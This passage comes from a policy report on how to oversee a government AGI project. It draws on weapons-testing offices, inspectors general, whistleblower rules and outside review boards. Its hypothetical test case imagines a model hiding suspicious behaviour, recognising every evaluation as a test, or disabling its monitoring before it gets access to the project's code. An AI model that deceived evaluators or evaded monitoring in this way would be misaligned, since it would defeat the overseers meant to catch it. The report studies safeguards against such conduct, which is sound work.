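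Another weakness, which predates the order, is that the Pentagon increasingly uses a fast-track route for new weapons that is outside the office's legal remit. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more of them. Staff warned GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests the law would otherwise require.

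#### Why the law did not protect the office

As far as the public record shows, nobody rewrote the office's findings or ordered it to change them. The rule that reports must reach Congress unaltered stayed in force throughout. But the rule protects only the reports the office produces, and a smaller office evaluates fewer weapons.

When Hegseth signed the order, the law already entitled the director to "sufficient" staff, but the people making the cut had wide discretion to decide what was sufficient. The duty to explain a director's dismissal to Congress also offered little protection, because the office had only an acting head at the time.

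Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. Until September 2027, it also barred the secretary from reducing seven named testing programmes without first sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days. These changes are in the U.S. Code, but the secretary still decides how much money is enough. In a spending law for 2026, Congress also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its testing, but the office had not done so by May.

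For an AGI project, Congress could set a minimum number of technical staff and a minimum share of the project's computing, rather than use the word "sufficient". Fixed numbers would soon be outdated in a field that changes this fast, so they would need revision. But an auditor can check a number, and a leader who ignores it is plainly breaking the law.

#### The disappearing reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. According to Defense News, an official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, because AI makes it much easier to piece together scattered facts. But the office had written these reports for public release, and the law requires it to produce an unrestricted version. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO),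 a nonprofit watchdog, argued that the removal appeared to break federal law and posted its own copies. It also found that the originals were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses (POGO 2026).

The Pentagon had done something similar after the September 2001 attacks. Tom Christie, who ran the office at the time, later told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie wanted the reports put back on the website.

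Congress still receives the reports. An AGI project's reports would have no public version to remove, so only the officials and lawmakers who received the classified version would read them.

### Israel's official dissenters

Israeli leaders could ignore the warnings of their devil's-advocate unit without shrinking it. The unit was created after the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel even though Israel's military intelligence directorate had good information about their preparations. The directorate's analysts were convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had better means of striking deep inside Israel. After an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, criticised the country's reliance on a single body's estimates, the directorate set up a small office to argue against its own conclusions.

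Yosef Kuperwasser, who had led the directorate's research division, described the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected. They criticised the directorate's papers and wrote their own about dangers that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and to the main decision-makers, which is a better channel than many assessors have.

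On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli news outlets later reported that the head of the unit had sent several warning memos in the preceding weeks, disputing the prevailing view that Hamas did not want a war. The full memos are still secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether they described an attack like the one that followed or only a general risk of escalation.

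The unit's official role as devil's advocate, which Betts warned about, does not seem to fully explain its failure, because a sincere dissenter did no better. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman of the New York Times reported in *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (2023) that a signals intelligence analyst had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel already had. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Senior officers who believed that Hamas was deterred could use that belief to dismiss both the unit and the analyst.

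The Israeli unit's memos did not delay any decisions, and a busy commander could read one, disagree with it and carry on. By contrast, the American test office can delay a production decision until its report arrives, and the stockpile law sets dates by which someone must act. An AGI project could require whoever receives a warning to answer it in writing within a few days and to name the evidence that would change their mind. This might not have helped in Israel, where the commanders sincerely thought the warnings were wrong, but trying to name such evidence might have led one of them to look for it.

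### The test case

Suppose the head of assessment in the test case runs such a team and reports to a board outside the project, under rules borrowed from the stockpile assessment and the test office. The director then loses several ways of getting a reassuring finding. The team decides what its report covers, so the director cannot limit the report to the tests the model passed. The staff who found the suspicious behaviour work for the head of assessment, so the director cannot move them to the next model. The board gets the full text, with the director's objections attached.

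The director might still put the evidence in a compartment the board cannot access. To prevent this, the board's members and some of their technical staff would need access to every compartment in the project before any dispute began.

Access to computing would be a more ordinary obstacle. To find out whether the model is hiding something or the tests are faulty, the team has to repeat many runs on machines that the project's engineers control. Two weeks before a launch, the engineers need those machines themselves. Even a cooperative director might have no free slot for three weeks, by which time the launch would have happened. The team would need a reserved share of computing that the director could not use for other work.

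The launch depends on what the rules require of the board. If they matched the weapons law, the project could deploy the model as soon as the board received the report, despite the accurate warning in it. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, a supermajority of the board would have to approve the launch, so members with unresolved doubts could delay it. The director might then propose a limited trial with 50 researchers. Since the model would be writing code for its successor, even a small trial could have lasting effects. A sensible rule would define deployment by what the model can change, regardless of how many people use it.

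The board would also read the intelligence reports about the rival. It might approve the launch to protect a three-month lead, and that could be the right decision. The team would still have done its job, because the board would have known about the suspicious runs when it decided.

In a first dispute like this, the safeguard would probably get the warning to the board. The team would be in more danger afterwards, especially if the launch slipped by a month and the extra runs found nothing wrong with the model. A year later, an efficiency review might conclude that the team was doing work the law did not require. The runs that exposed the odd behaviour were not among the required tests, so a smaller team would probably drop them first. Its next report could then be honest, complete and unaltered, but contain nothing alarming because the team had stopped doing the runs that might reveal a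 problem.

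## Inspectors general

In the American government, an inspector general looks for waste, fraud and broken rules, and reports to both the head of the agency and Congress. An inspector general would usually be the one to do checks such as comparing an evaluation team's test logs from two different years, which might show that the team had dropped its most revealing tests.

### What the 1978 Act allows

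Most inspectors general operate under the Inspector General Act of 1978, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal. They can read their agency's records, subpoena documents from its contractors and take tips through a hotline. They choose what to investigate, and in most agencies the head cannot stop an inquiry. Twice a year they report to the agency's head, who has 30 days to send the report to Congress and may attach comments. They cannot order the agency to change anything, so their influence depends on who reads their findings.

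Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if the government ran an AGI project through defence contracts, the Pentagon's inspector general could oversee it. The public would see that office's twice-yearly reports, except for parts that might harm national security. But the defence secretary, unlike most agency heads, can halt an inquiry that involves intelligence or operational plans, and must then explain the decision to Congress.

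### How the intelligence versions differ

The CIA had inspectors general for decades, including Kirkpatrick, who investigated the Bay of Pigs, but the director could dismiss them at will. Congress did not establish the office in law until 1989. Kaiser (1989) found in *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* that the new office had more autonomy than the old one but less than its counterparts in other agencies.

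Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints the CIA's inspector general with the Senate's consent, but the CIA director supervises the inspector general's work. The director can forbid the inspector general to start, continue or finish any inquiry, or to issue a subpoena, if this is necessary "to protect vital national security interests". The director must then send the House and Senate intelligence committees a statement of reasons within seven days, and the inspector general can send them comments on it.

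Since 2010 the whole intelligence community has also had an inspector general, under the director of national intelligence. The director has the same power to stop inquiries. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* section, officials cannot refuse this inspector general a document merely because it is highly classified or belongs to a compartment, a rule that would be valuable in an AGI project. If the inspector general has tried everything and still cannot get important documents, he or she must tell the committees immediately.

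Staffing is a weaker point. The CIA's inspector general makes the final decision on whom to hire, except for "security-based determinations". If the agency's security officers refused to clear an AI researcher, the inspector general could not overrule them.

### The urgent-concern route

A cleared employee who thinks something is badly wrong can report it to Congress through the inspector general if it meets the legal definition of an "urgent concern," but cannot simply call a senator and describe it.

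| Step | Time limit | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An employee or contractor takes a complaint to the inspector general | None | The complaint does not fit the legal definition |
| The inspector general decides whether it appears credible and sends it to the director | 14 days | The inspector general finds it not credible, or cannot tell |
| The director forwards it to the intelligence committees | 7 days | The director denies having a duty to forward it |
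| If the inspector general has not found it credible, the employee may go to the committees directly, after getting the director's instructions on how to do so securely | None | The director gives no instructions |

Courts cannot review what the director or the inspector general does at any of these steps. While waiting, the employee may tell the committees that a complaint exists and when it was filed, but not what it contains.

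The definition of an "urgent concern" could exclude many worries about an AGI model. It includes a "serious or flagrant problem" in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or retaliation against someone who reported such a problem. A project run by the Energy Department might not count as an intelligence activity. The definition also excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and a director could easily describe a dispute over whether a 2% risk is acceptable as a policy disagreement.

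Employees of intelligence agencies have weaker protection against retaliation than most civil servants, who can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board under the Whistleblower Protection Act. That Act does not cover the CIA, the NSA or other intelligence agencies. A 2012 presidential directive and a 2014 law forbid reprisals against their staff, including through decisions about security clearances. An employee who suffers a reprisal can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the head of the agency.

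### Three cases from before 2025

#### The CIA's interrogation report

In January 2003 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, began a review of the agency's secret interrogation programme. The head of clandestine operations had passed on allegations that officers were using unauthorised methods on a prisoner, and other employees were worried about human rights. Helgerson's report, *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), described officers threatening a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. It also found that interrogators had waterboarded one man 183 times, and that their waterboarding technique differed from the one Justice Department lawyers had approved.

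This was the most thorough review of the programme while it was running, and it came ten years before the Senate committee's study. It led George Tenet, the CIA's director, to suspend the techniques in June 2004, but the agency was using them again within months. In Congress, only the leaders of the intelligence committees could read the report until September 2006. The public saw most of it in 2009, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued.

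In 2007 a later director, Michael Hayden, had one of his aides examine whether Helgerson's office had treated CIA officers fairly. The New York Times revealed the inquiry that October. Hayden's concern was reasonable, since some officers had spent years under investigation and a powerful inspector general can be unfair. But an inspector general may hesitate to open the next difficult case when the director is investigating his office. In early 2008 Helgerson agreed to appoint an ombudsman and a quality control officer, and to record more interviews. Because Hayden had not forbidden any inquiry, he did not have to explain himself to Congress within seven days.

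#### The NSA's surveillance programme

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect some communications without the court orders that the law normally required. The agency's inspector general did not get access to the programme until August 2002. His staff then checked whether analysts were keeping to the president's authorisation.

The NSA's auditors checked compliance with the programme's authorisation, but they could not check whether the authorisation itself was lawful because they had not seen the legal justification for it. In late 2003, according to Barton Gellman's *Angler* (2008), Inspector General Joel Brenner and a senior NSA lawyer asked to read the Justice Department's legal opinion on the programme. David Addington, the vice president's counsel, refused. A few months later, new officials at the Justice Department concluded that part of the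 programme had no sound legal basis, and the president changed the programme after several of them prepared to resign.

#### The Ukraine complaint

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had used a phone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent within the 14 days the law allowed. The acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, then had a week to forward it to Congress. He consulted Justice Department lawyers, who advised that he had no duty to send it because a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

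Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed but did not disclose its contents. They received the full text on 25 September, about three weeks late, after a subpoena and a public dispute. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence accused Atkinson of relying on second-hand information and biased witnesses. The officer had not heard the call. But an inspector general has only to decide, within 14 days, whether a complaint appears credible, and the White House's own record of the call supported the complaint's main account of it.

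In 2022 Congress closed the gap that Maguire had used. It removed the words about the director's authority from the definition of an urgent concern and gave inspectors general the sole power within the executive branch to decide what counts as one. It did not change what the last row of the table above describes.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department. They learned of it in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Trump gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the "detailed and case-specific reasons" that the law required for each removal. Congress had added the wording about reasons in 2022, after Trump dismissed Atkinson and others.

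Eight of the 17 sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that President Trump had broken the law, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). But she refused to reinstate them, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The government argued that the notice rule itself was unconstitutional. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, supported the government in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), arguing that presidents can remove such officials at will.

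Reyes deferred the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's removal powers in *Slaughter*. By July 2026 both sides were preparing to ask her for a final judgment. Even if the inspectors general win, they will probably get money rather than their jobs. A president willing to have the government pay them can still fire inspectors general immediately, so the notice rule is a weak protection against replacement.

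Replacing acting inspectors general is less noticeable but may matter as much. The president can temporarily fill a vacancy with someone from any inspector general's staff. Government Executive reported that Trump had replaced three acting heads by September 2025. One of them, at the Education Department, had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation. The timing does not prove that this was the reason for the replacement, but other acting heads could conclude that it was.

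### The complaint that took eight months

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the office of the intelligence community's inspector general. Kirk reported to her. According to four members of Congress in a letter from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025), the office's acting counsel asked about the legal basis for the appointment, and Gabbard removed the counsel 48 hours later. The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, called the removal "contrary to law". Gabbard's press secretary responded that Kirk had found deliberate politicisation in the office.

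Democratic congressman Lynch (2025) cited a warning from the inspectors general's council that the arrangement created "significant independence issues". Apart from any pressure on Johnson, the adviser's presence could deter complaints, because an employee thinking of reporting the director would wonder whether the director's adviser might see the file.

At the time, the office was handling such a complaint from an intelligence employee, who alleged that officials had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report for political purposes and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime for similar reasons. The employee's lawyers describe the sequence of events in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). They are advocates, but they quote the inspector general's letter to Congress for the most important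 dates.

On 4 June 2025 Johnson found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. The employee heard this on 6 June and asked the same day for instructions on contacting the committees. Three days later Johnson received new evidence and found the first allegation not credible. The employee's lawyers say nobody told their client about this for eight months, although the law requires an inspector general to report each action to the complainant within three days.

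The change did not affect the employee's right to go to Congress. The inspector general's office asked Gabbard's lawyers for the security instructions at least once a month but did not receive them. Christopher Fox, the Senate-confirmed inspector general who took over in October, showed the complaint to eight congressional leaders on 2 February 2026. They had to return it after reading and could not take notes. Fox showed it to them shortly after the Wall Street Journal reported on the delay, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*.

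Gabbard denied obstructing the complaint. Newsday reported her account that she believed the matter had ended when the inspector general's office found the complaint not credible, and that she learned only in December that she still needed to act. Fox also blamed the delay on the complexity of the material, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*. He said he would not have classed the complaint as an urgent concern. The Republican chairman of the Senate committee thought the complaint was an attempt to undermine the president.

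The complaint may well have been weak. But the route exists partly so that Congress can hear complaints that an inspector general doubts, and it failed to do that for eight months. If Gabbard's account is accurate, nobody planned the failure. One lawyer did not pass on a message, and there was no deadline to make anyone notice. As her office's general counsel later noted, the law sets no time limit for the instructions.

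After the complaint was delivered, congressional leaders asked for the intelligence report behind it, but Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). On 24 February the employee was still waiting for the instructions. Gabbard has since left office. In August 2026 Trump nominated Kirk to run the Interior Department's inspector general's office, Kornfield (2026) reported in *Trump nominates loyalist to office that would oversee Reflecting Pool review*.

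The law already deals with some conflicts of interest. If a complaint would create one for the CIA's director, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence instead. The law names no substitute when the complaint is about the director of national intelligence. For an AGI project, Congress could name a substitute for every official in the chain, and let the employee go straight to the committees' own security officers if instructions did not arrive within, say, seven days.

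### Checking the rules and judging the model

Even an unobstructed inspector general would do a different job from a safety assessor. An audit compares what happened with what should have happened. Suppose a project's rules require 200 tests before a model goes into internal use. An auditor could discover that staff ran only 194 and copied the last six results from an older model. That would be a serious finding, and making it would take little knowledge of AI. But if staff ran all 200, the auditor would report full compliance even if the model had recognised every one as a test.

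Helgerson likewise reached his firmest conclusions where he could compare the interrogators' conduct with a written authorisation. He reported that the programme had produced intelligence, but that the effectiveness of particular techniques was harder to measure.

Auditing would still catch many problems, including lapses like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's screening for dangerous requests. A project might have many such gaps, and some could be more dangerous than the subtle problems researchers worry about.

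The people who usually get these jobs would be less able to go further. The CIA's inspector general must have shown ability in accounting, auditing, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration or investigation. None of these skills would help much in deciding whether a model was hiding something.

### A special inspector general for AGI

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an office for the AGI project alone, with specialist staff. It could recruit from independent testing groups and from risk management in other dangerous industries. The staff would check that the project followed its safety rules and look for risks the rules did not cover.

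The two precedents in the proposal are the special inspectors general for Afghanistan's reconstruction and for the bank bailout that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Both had a single subject and could build expertise in it. The bailout office's investigations led to hundreds of criminal convictions. Congress barred the State and Defense departments from stopping the Afghanistan office's audits, giving that office a stronger position than the CIA's inspector general has.

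The Afghanistan office nevertheless lost some of its evidence. In 2017 the American-led command in Kabul classified figures on Afghan forces' strength and casualties that the office had been publishing. In 2019 the command stopped assessing how many districts the Afghan government controlled, so the office had no new figures to report. An AGI project could likewise deprive an inspector general of evidence without interfering with an audit, by ending a series of measurements that looked bad, unless the law required it to continue them.

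The office also did not always pass on its most troubling material. Its staff interviewed hundreds of people about what had gone wrong in Afghanistan, and many were far gloomier than officials had been in public. The office left much of this out of its reports. The Washington Post published the interviews in 2019 after suing for them. An inspector general who needs candid witnesses has reasons to protect them, but here protecting them also hid a general pessimism about the war.

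Both offices mostly traced money, and a contract or a bank transfer is either proper or not. The AGI office would have to argue about evidence with the people who built the model, so it would need computing power and access to the weights as well as subpoenas. It would then start to resemble a second evaluation team, which could be useful, particularly in a project with no rival laboratory to criticise it. But an inspector general who has declared a model safe will find it harder to investigate later why everyone missed a problem. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves risk estimates to the risk monitoring team, which reduces this danger as long as the auditors criticise that team's methods without judging the model's safety themselves.

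### Whether AI risk is "substantial and specific"

Inspectors general can investigate complaints about "a substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety", a phrase that also appears in the laws protecting civilian whistleblowers and many contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this standard fits AI. Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen, so an employee could struggle to prove that the danger was substantial or specific.

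In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered the phrase in the case of a police chief who had told a newspaper that staff shortages were endangering the public. The court looked at how likely, how soon and how severe the harm would be. An AGI researcher could easily show that the harm would be severe, but might not be able to show that it was likely or would come soon. A general warning that advanced AI could escape human control would probably be too vague. Logs of a particular model disabling its monitoring, a week before it gets access to the project's code, would be much stronger evidence.

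Inspectors general can also investigate broken rules and mismanagement, so detailed safety rules would give a project's staff more grounds for complaints. An employee would only have to prove that someone had skipped a required step, not that a model was dangerous.

Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions a broader test from another proposal, which would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. This test is generous, because an anxious employee could believe that about almost any disclosure. It seems reasonable for complaints to a cleared inspector general, where a false alarm wastes some time but reveals no secrets. A government would have a better case for a stricter test if the employee went to the press. Whichever test is used, the contractor protection that Hastings-Woodhouse cites exempts intelligence agencies, so Congress would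 have to extend it if an intelligence agency ran the project.

### The test case

Suppose the project in the test case belongs to an agency with rules like the CIA's, and a member of the team that has the troubling evidence complains on the first day. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has another week to send it to Congress. The model goes into use on the fourteenth day, so even if both deadlines are met, it could have been writing code for its successor for seven days by the time Congress receives the complaint.

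The process could move faster if the inspector general saw at once that the problem was serious. The inspector general would then have to report it to the agency's head immediately, and the head would have seven days to tell the committees. That could leave about a week before the launch. But someone would have to understand the evidence on the day it arrived, which is the best argument for having technical staff. Even if the inspector general concluded that the evidence was alarming, they could not stop the launch.

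An inspector general would be more useful against a director who tries to engineer a reassuring sign-off. Putting the evidence in a classified compartment would not be enough to keep it from an inspector general who had the same right of access as the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. Records would show who moved the assessment team to the next model and when. The director would know this in advance and might act more carefully.

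Yet the director may have broken no rule, and an auditor could find nothing improper. The model passed every required test, the finding accurately reports that, and managers routinely move staff between projects. If the project's rules required every safety finding to list the evidence against it, including evidence from tests that nobody had required, leaving out the team's runs would be a violation. An inspector general could prove that violation without knowing whether the model was safe.

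## Cleared outside reviewers and whether their verdict should bind

An inspector general could prove that a director left evidence out of a finding, but someone else would have to judge what the evidence meant. The government could ask outside experts to do this. It would give them security clearances, add them to the project's access lists and let them examine the model and its records. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the nearest commercial equivalent, though METR needed only the company's permission.

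Outside reviewers would not lose their jobs if the project stopped. But they would know less about it than its staff, and would depend on the staff to show them what mattered. The United States has long used three kinds of outside expert in secret work.

| | Who chooses them | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing board created by law | The president nominates and the Senate confirms | What the law entitles them to see | Give formal advice, which officials may have to answer |
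| Advisory scientists under contract | The group picks its members, and an agency decides whether to pay for it | What the agency shows them for each study | Answer the questions the agency asks |
| Federally funded research centre | The centre hires its own staff, and an agency sponsors it | What the sponsor's tasks require | Run tests and analyses for the sponsor |

### The nuclear safety board

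The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the closest precedent, because it has reviewed another department's secret weapons plants for more than three decades. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes an agency of about 110 people that oversees roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors at five of the sites watch the work and write weekly reports.

Since the board cannot stop the Energy Department's work, its main power is to make formal recommendations, which it must publish. In January 2024, for example, it recommended that the department improve its rules for moving radioactive material, after finding that Los Alamos had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle crashing off a steep cliff. A secretary who rejects a recommendation must do so publicly. In a classified AGI project, a rejection would probably stay secret, so the power to make recommendations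 would be much weaker.

#### The 2018 dispute over access

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for its dealings with the board. The board's technical director warned that the order could reduce the number of facilities open to the board by about 70%, Defense Daily reported. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order restricted the board's access to information in ways the law did not. The order also broke with the long-standing practice of letting the board's staff attend certain meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads.

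Congress amended the law in December 2019 to confirm the board's access, and the department replaced the order the following June. In 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on how they would work together. Congress corrected the problem, but the board had to wait about two years, and an AGI project might train several generations of models in that time.

The board also had internal problems. Two outside assessments in 2018 blamed its declining effectiveness mainly on feuding among its members. Congress responded by barring members from staying after their terms expired, except to preserve a quorum (the minimum number needed to vote). The feuding members eventually left, but new ones arrived slowly.

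#### A board with one member

The board last had all five members in 2017. It lacked its quorum of three from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost it again in January 2025, when its chair left. The acting chairman's term ended in October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). He could not stay on because there was no longer a quorum to preserve. The only member left was Patricia Lee, whose nomination and confirmation had taken more than a year.

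Without a quorum, the staff can keep inspecting, but officials told GAO that the board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. Leaders who want to prevent both can therefore leave seats empty, which attracts less attention than dismissing members. The earlier gap occurred under a different president, so neglect may be as good an explanation for the vacancies as hostility.

The department has meanwhile been restricting what the remaining staff can see. In January 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that officials had conditionally approved a fire safety exemption for an underground laboratory that does experiments on nuclear weapon materials. The department's own experts had concluded that the exemption was not technically justifiable. Officials approved it during the five months in which the board's staff were trying to discuss the matter.

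In March two senior Energy Department officials sent site managers a memorandum about the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). They described the board as advisory, forbade staff to give it draft safety standards or internal deliberations, and told them to refer doubtful requests to headquarters. In April the board published the memorandum with a rebuttal (DNFSB, 2026). By law the board has "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary, and the secretary can refuse only a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties.

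The department has a reasonable argument about the board's remit, which does not cover non-nuclear buildings or warhead design. The department is also the one responsible if something goes wrong. But its position on draft standards is weak, because Congress rejected much the same restriction after 2018. If the department settles such disputes, it also decides what its own reviewers need to know. Some officials gave the missing quorum as a reason for not answering requests, so the vacancies had begun to deprive the board of information as well as votes.

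By July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) was calling its access problems the most significant in its history. It listed eight explicit refusals in six months. In one, the department withheld its experts' technical reviews of two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, saying the documents were "intended strictly for internal purposes". An AGI project could give the same reason for withholding the analysis behind a safety case. The board also had to abandon a review of the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electrical current.

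The board has since stopped posting its inspectors' reports online while it and the department review how sensitive they are, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. In November, Neugeboren (2026) described continuing limits on the board's access at the Nevada site, including to schedules of highly hazardous activities, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. No public evidence links the lost access to an accident. But the board now has few members, less information and less publicity, although the law that created it still provides for a full board, access to information and public reporting.

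### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks counterterrorism programmes for harm to people's rights, and its five members can read classified records across the government. The board was originally part of the White House, whose staff made more than 200 changes to the board's first report in 2007, and one member resigned in protest. Congress then made the board an independent agency, but it had no members until 2012.

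Its best-known report, from January 2014, examined the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The board found no threat to the United States where the collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three of the five members concluded that it had no sound legal basis. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. The board had unusual help, because Edward Snowden had revealed the programme in 2013 and the public was already arguing about it. If the programme had still been secret, the board's conclusions would have had far less influence.

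In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum. Two of them sued. A judge ruled in their favour in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The law that created the board did not expressly say that the president needed a reason to dismiss them, which made their case harder.

### Scientists under contract

JASON is a group of academic scientists who have studied secret defence problems for the government for about six decades. It can be blunt with its sponsors. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on ageing plutonium and concluded that the cores of most types of American warhead would last at least a century. This weakened the case for a large new factory to make replacement cores.

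The JASON group chooses its own members. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that then sponsored the group, asked it to admit three people the agency had picked. JASON refused, and DARPA withdrew its support. Another Pentagon office soon took over as sponsor.

In March 2019 the Pentagon let JASON's contract expire. It cited changing requirements, and press reports described the move as a way to save money, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOD Advisory Panel Disbanded*. The contract had allowed agencies to spend up to $45 million over five years (International Business Times, 2019), a small sum by defence standards. Many in Congress learned of the decision only when a member raised it at a hearing on 9 April (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). Legislators of both parties protested the decision.

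The National Nuclear Security Administration, which also used JASON's advice, stepped in with a contract that ran until January 2020, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). The contract was worth $5 million and paid for three studies (Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019)). By the end of 2019, JASON had also completed a study for the National Science Foundation.

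Nothing public shows that the Pentagon was punishing JASON for a particular finding. The group survived losing its contract both times because another office wanted its advice. A single AGI project would be the only customer for reviews of its models, so scientists who lost that contract would have nowhere else to take their work.

### Research centres and the plan to use them

A federally funded research centre is a private, usually nonprofit organisation with a long-term agreement to work for a government agency. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs several, supplied much of the technical expertise behind the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that when Defence Secretary Hegseth cut that office in 2025, the institute received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for it.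 The institute's president told staff it could not keep its workforce at the same size. Its leaders had thought such an outcome unlikely.

The institute's analysts worked outside the Pentagon, but the money for their reviews came through the office they supported, so Hegseth could end their work without finding fault with it.

The Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 plan would have the defence department designate qualified centres to check the classified tests of commercial AI models. Cleared officials would still decide which models count as covered frontier models. The proposal takes this division of labour from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test the services and government officials approve them.

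The plan would be quick to start because the centres already work for the defence department, though the proposal accepts that another layer of review would take time and money. The plan's weakness is its choice of assessors. The NSA sponsors one of the named centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. That centre might do careful work, but it would be checking the agency that pays for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* praises research centres partly because a long partnership with a sponsor keeps them aligned with the government's priorities. In a government AGI project, that alignment would be a reason to choose other assessors.

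Congress could reduce the problem by paying a centre through an agency with no stake in the project. It could also fund several years of reviews in advance and require the government to explain any early cancellation to the committees. The centre would still need the project's cooperation to see the model. The proposal also covers only hacking ability, and would have to cover much more to be useful for AGI.

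### Team B and the choice of experts

Outside experts can also be wrong, especially when chosen for their opinions. In the mid-1970s, critics of the CIA thought it was underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders use its secret evidence to write competing estimates. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet aims and came to be called Team B. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen people with a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies had.

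The panel reached darker conclusions. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as the Soviets actually had. It also looked for a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound, found no evidence of one, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed it. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official, described these errors in *Killing Détente* (1998).

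Pipes defended the exercise, arguing that CIA analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The agency had made mistakes of its own. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy spent on defence. There was a good case for letting outsiders challenge the CIA, but a panel with a wider range of views would probably have done it better.

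Team B's reasoning about submarines would be tempting in an AGI project, because a lack of evidence sometimes does mean that a model is hiding something. Reviewers chosen for their pessimism could treat every clean test as a sign of concealment, while those chosen for their optimism could treat it as proof of safety. A project could include both kinds of reviewer or ask an outside body for nominations. Under the nuclear safety board's law, for example, the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.

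### A board that has to approve

In Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, Congress would create a board for an AGI project, with experts appointed on the model of the nuclear safety board. But a supermajority of these experts would have to approve each checkpoint, giving them votes that the physicists who advised on the atomic bomb in 1945 did not have. They would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site.

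Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write the full safety case the board would require for models far more capable than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A simple majority of the board could settle smaller, reversible matters, such as a new testing method. The board would decide only questions of technical safety and leave strategy and diplomacy to others, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that safety questions will sometimes overlap with these.

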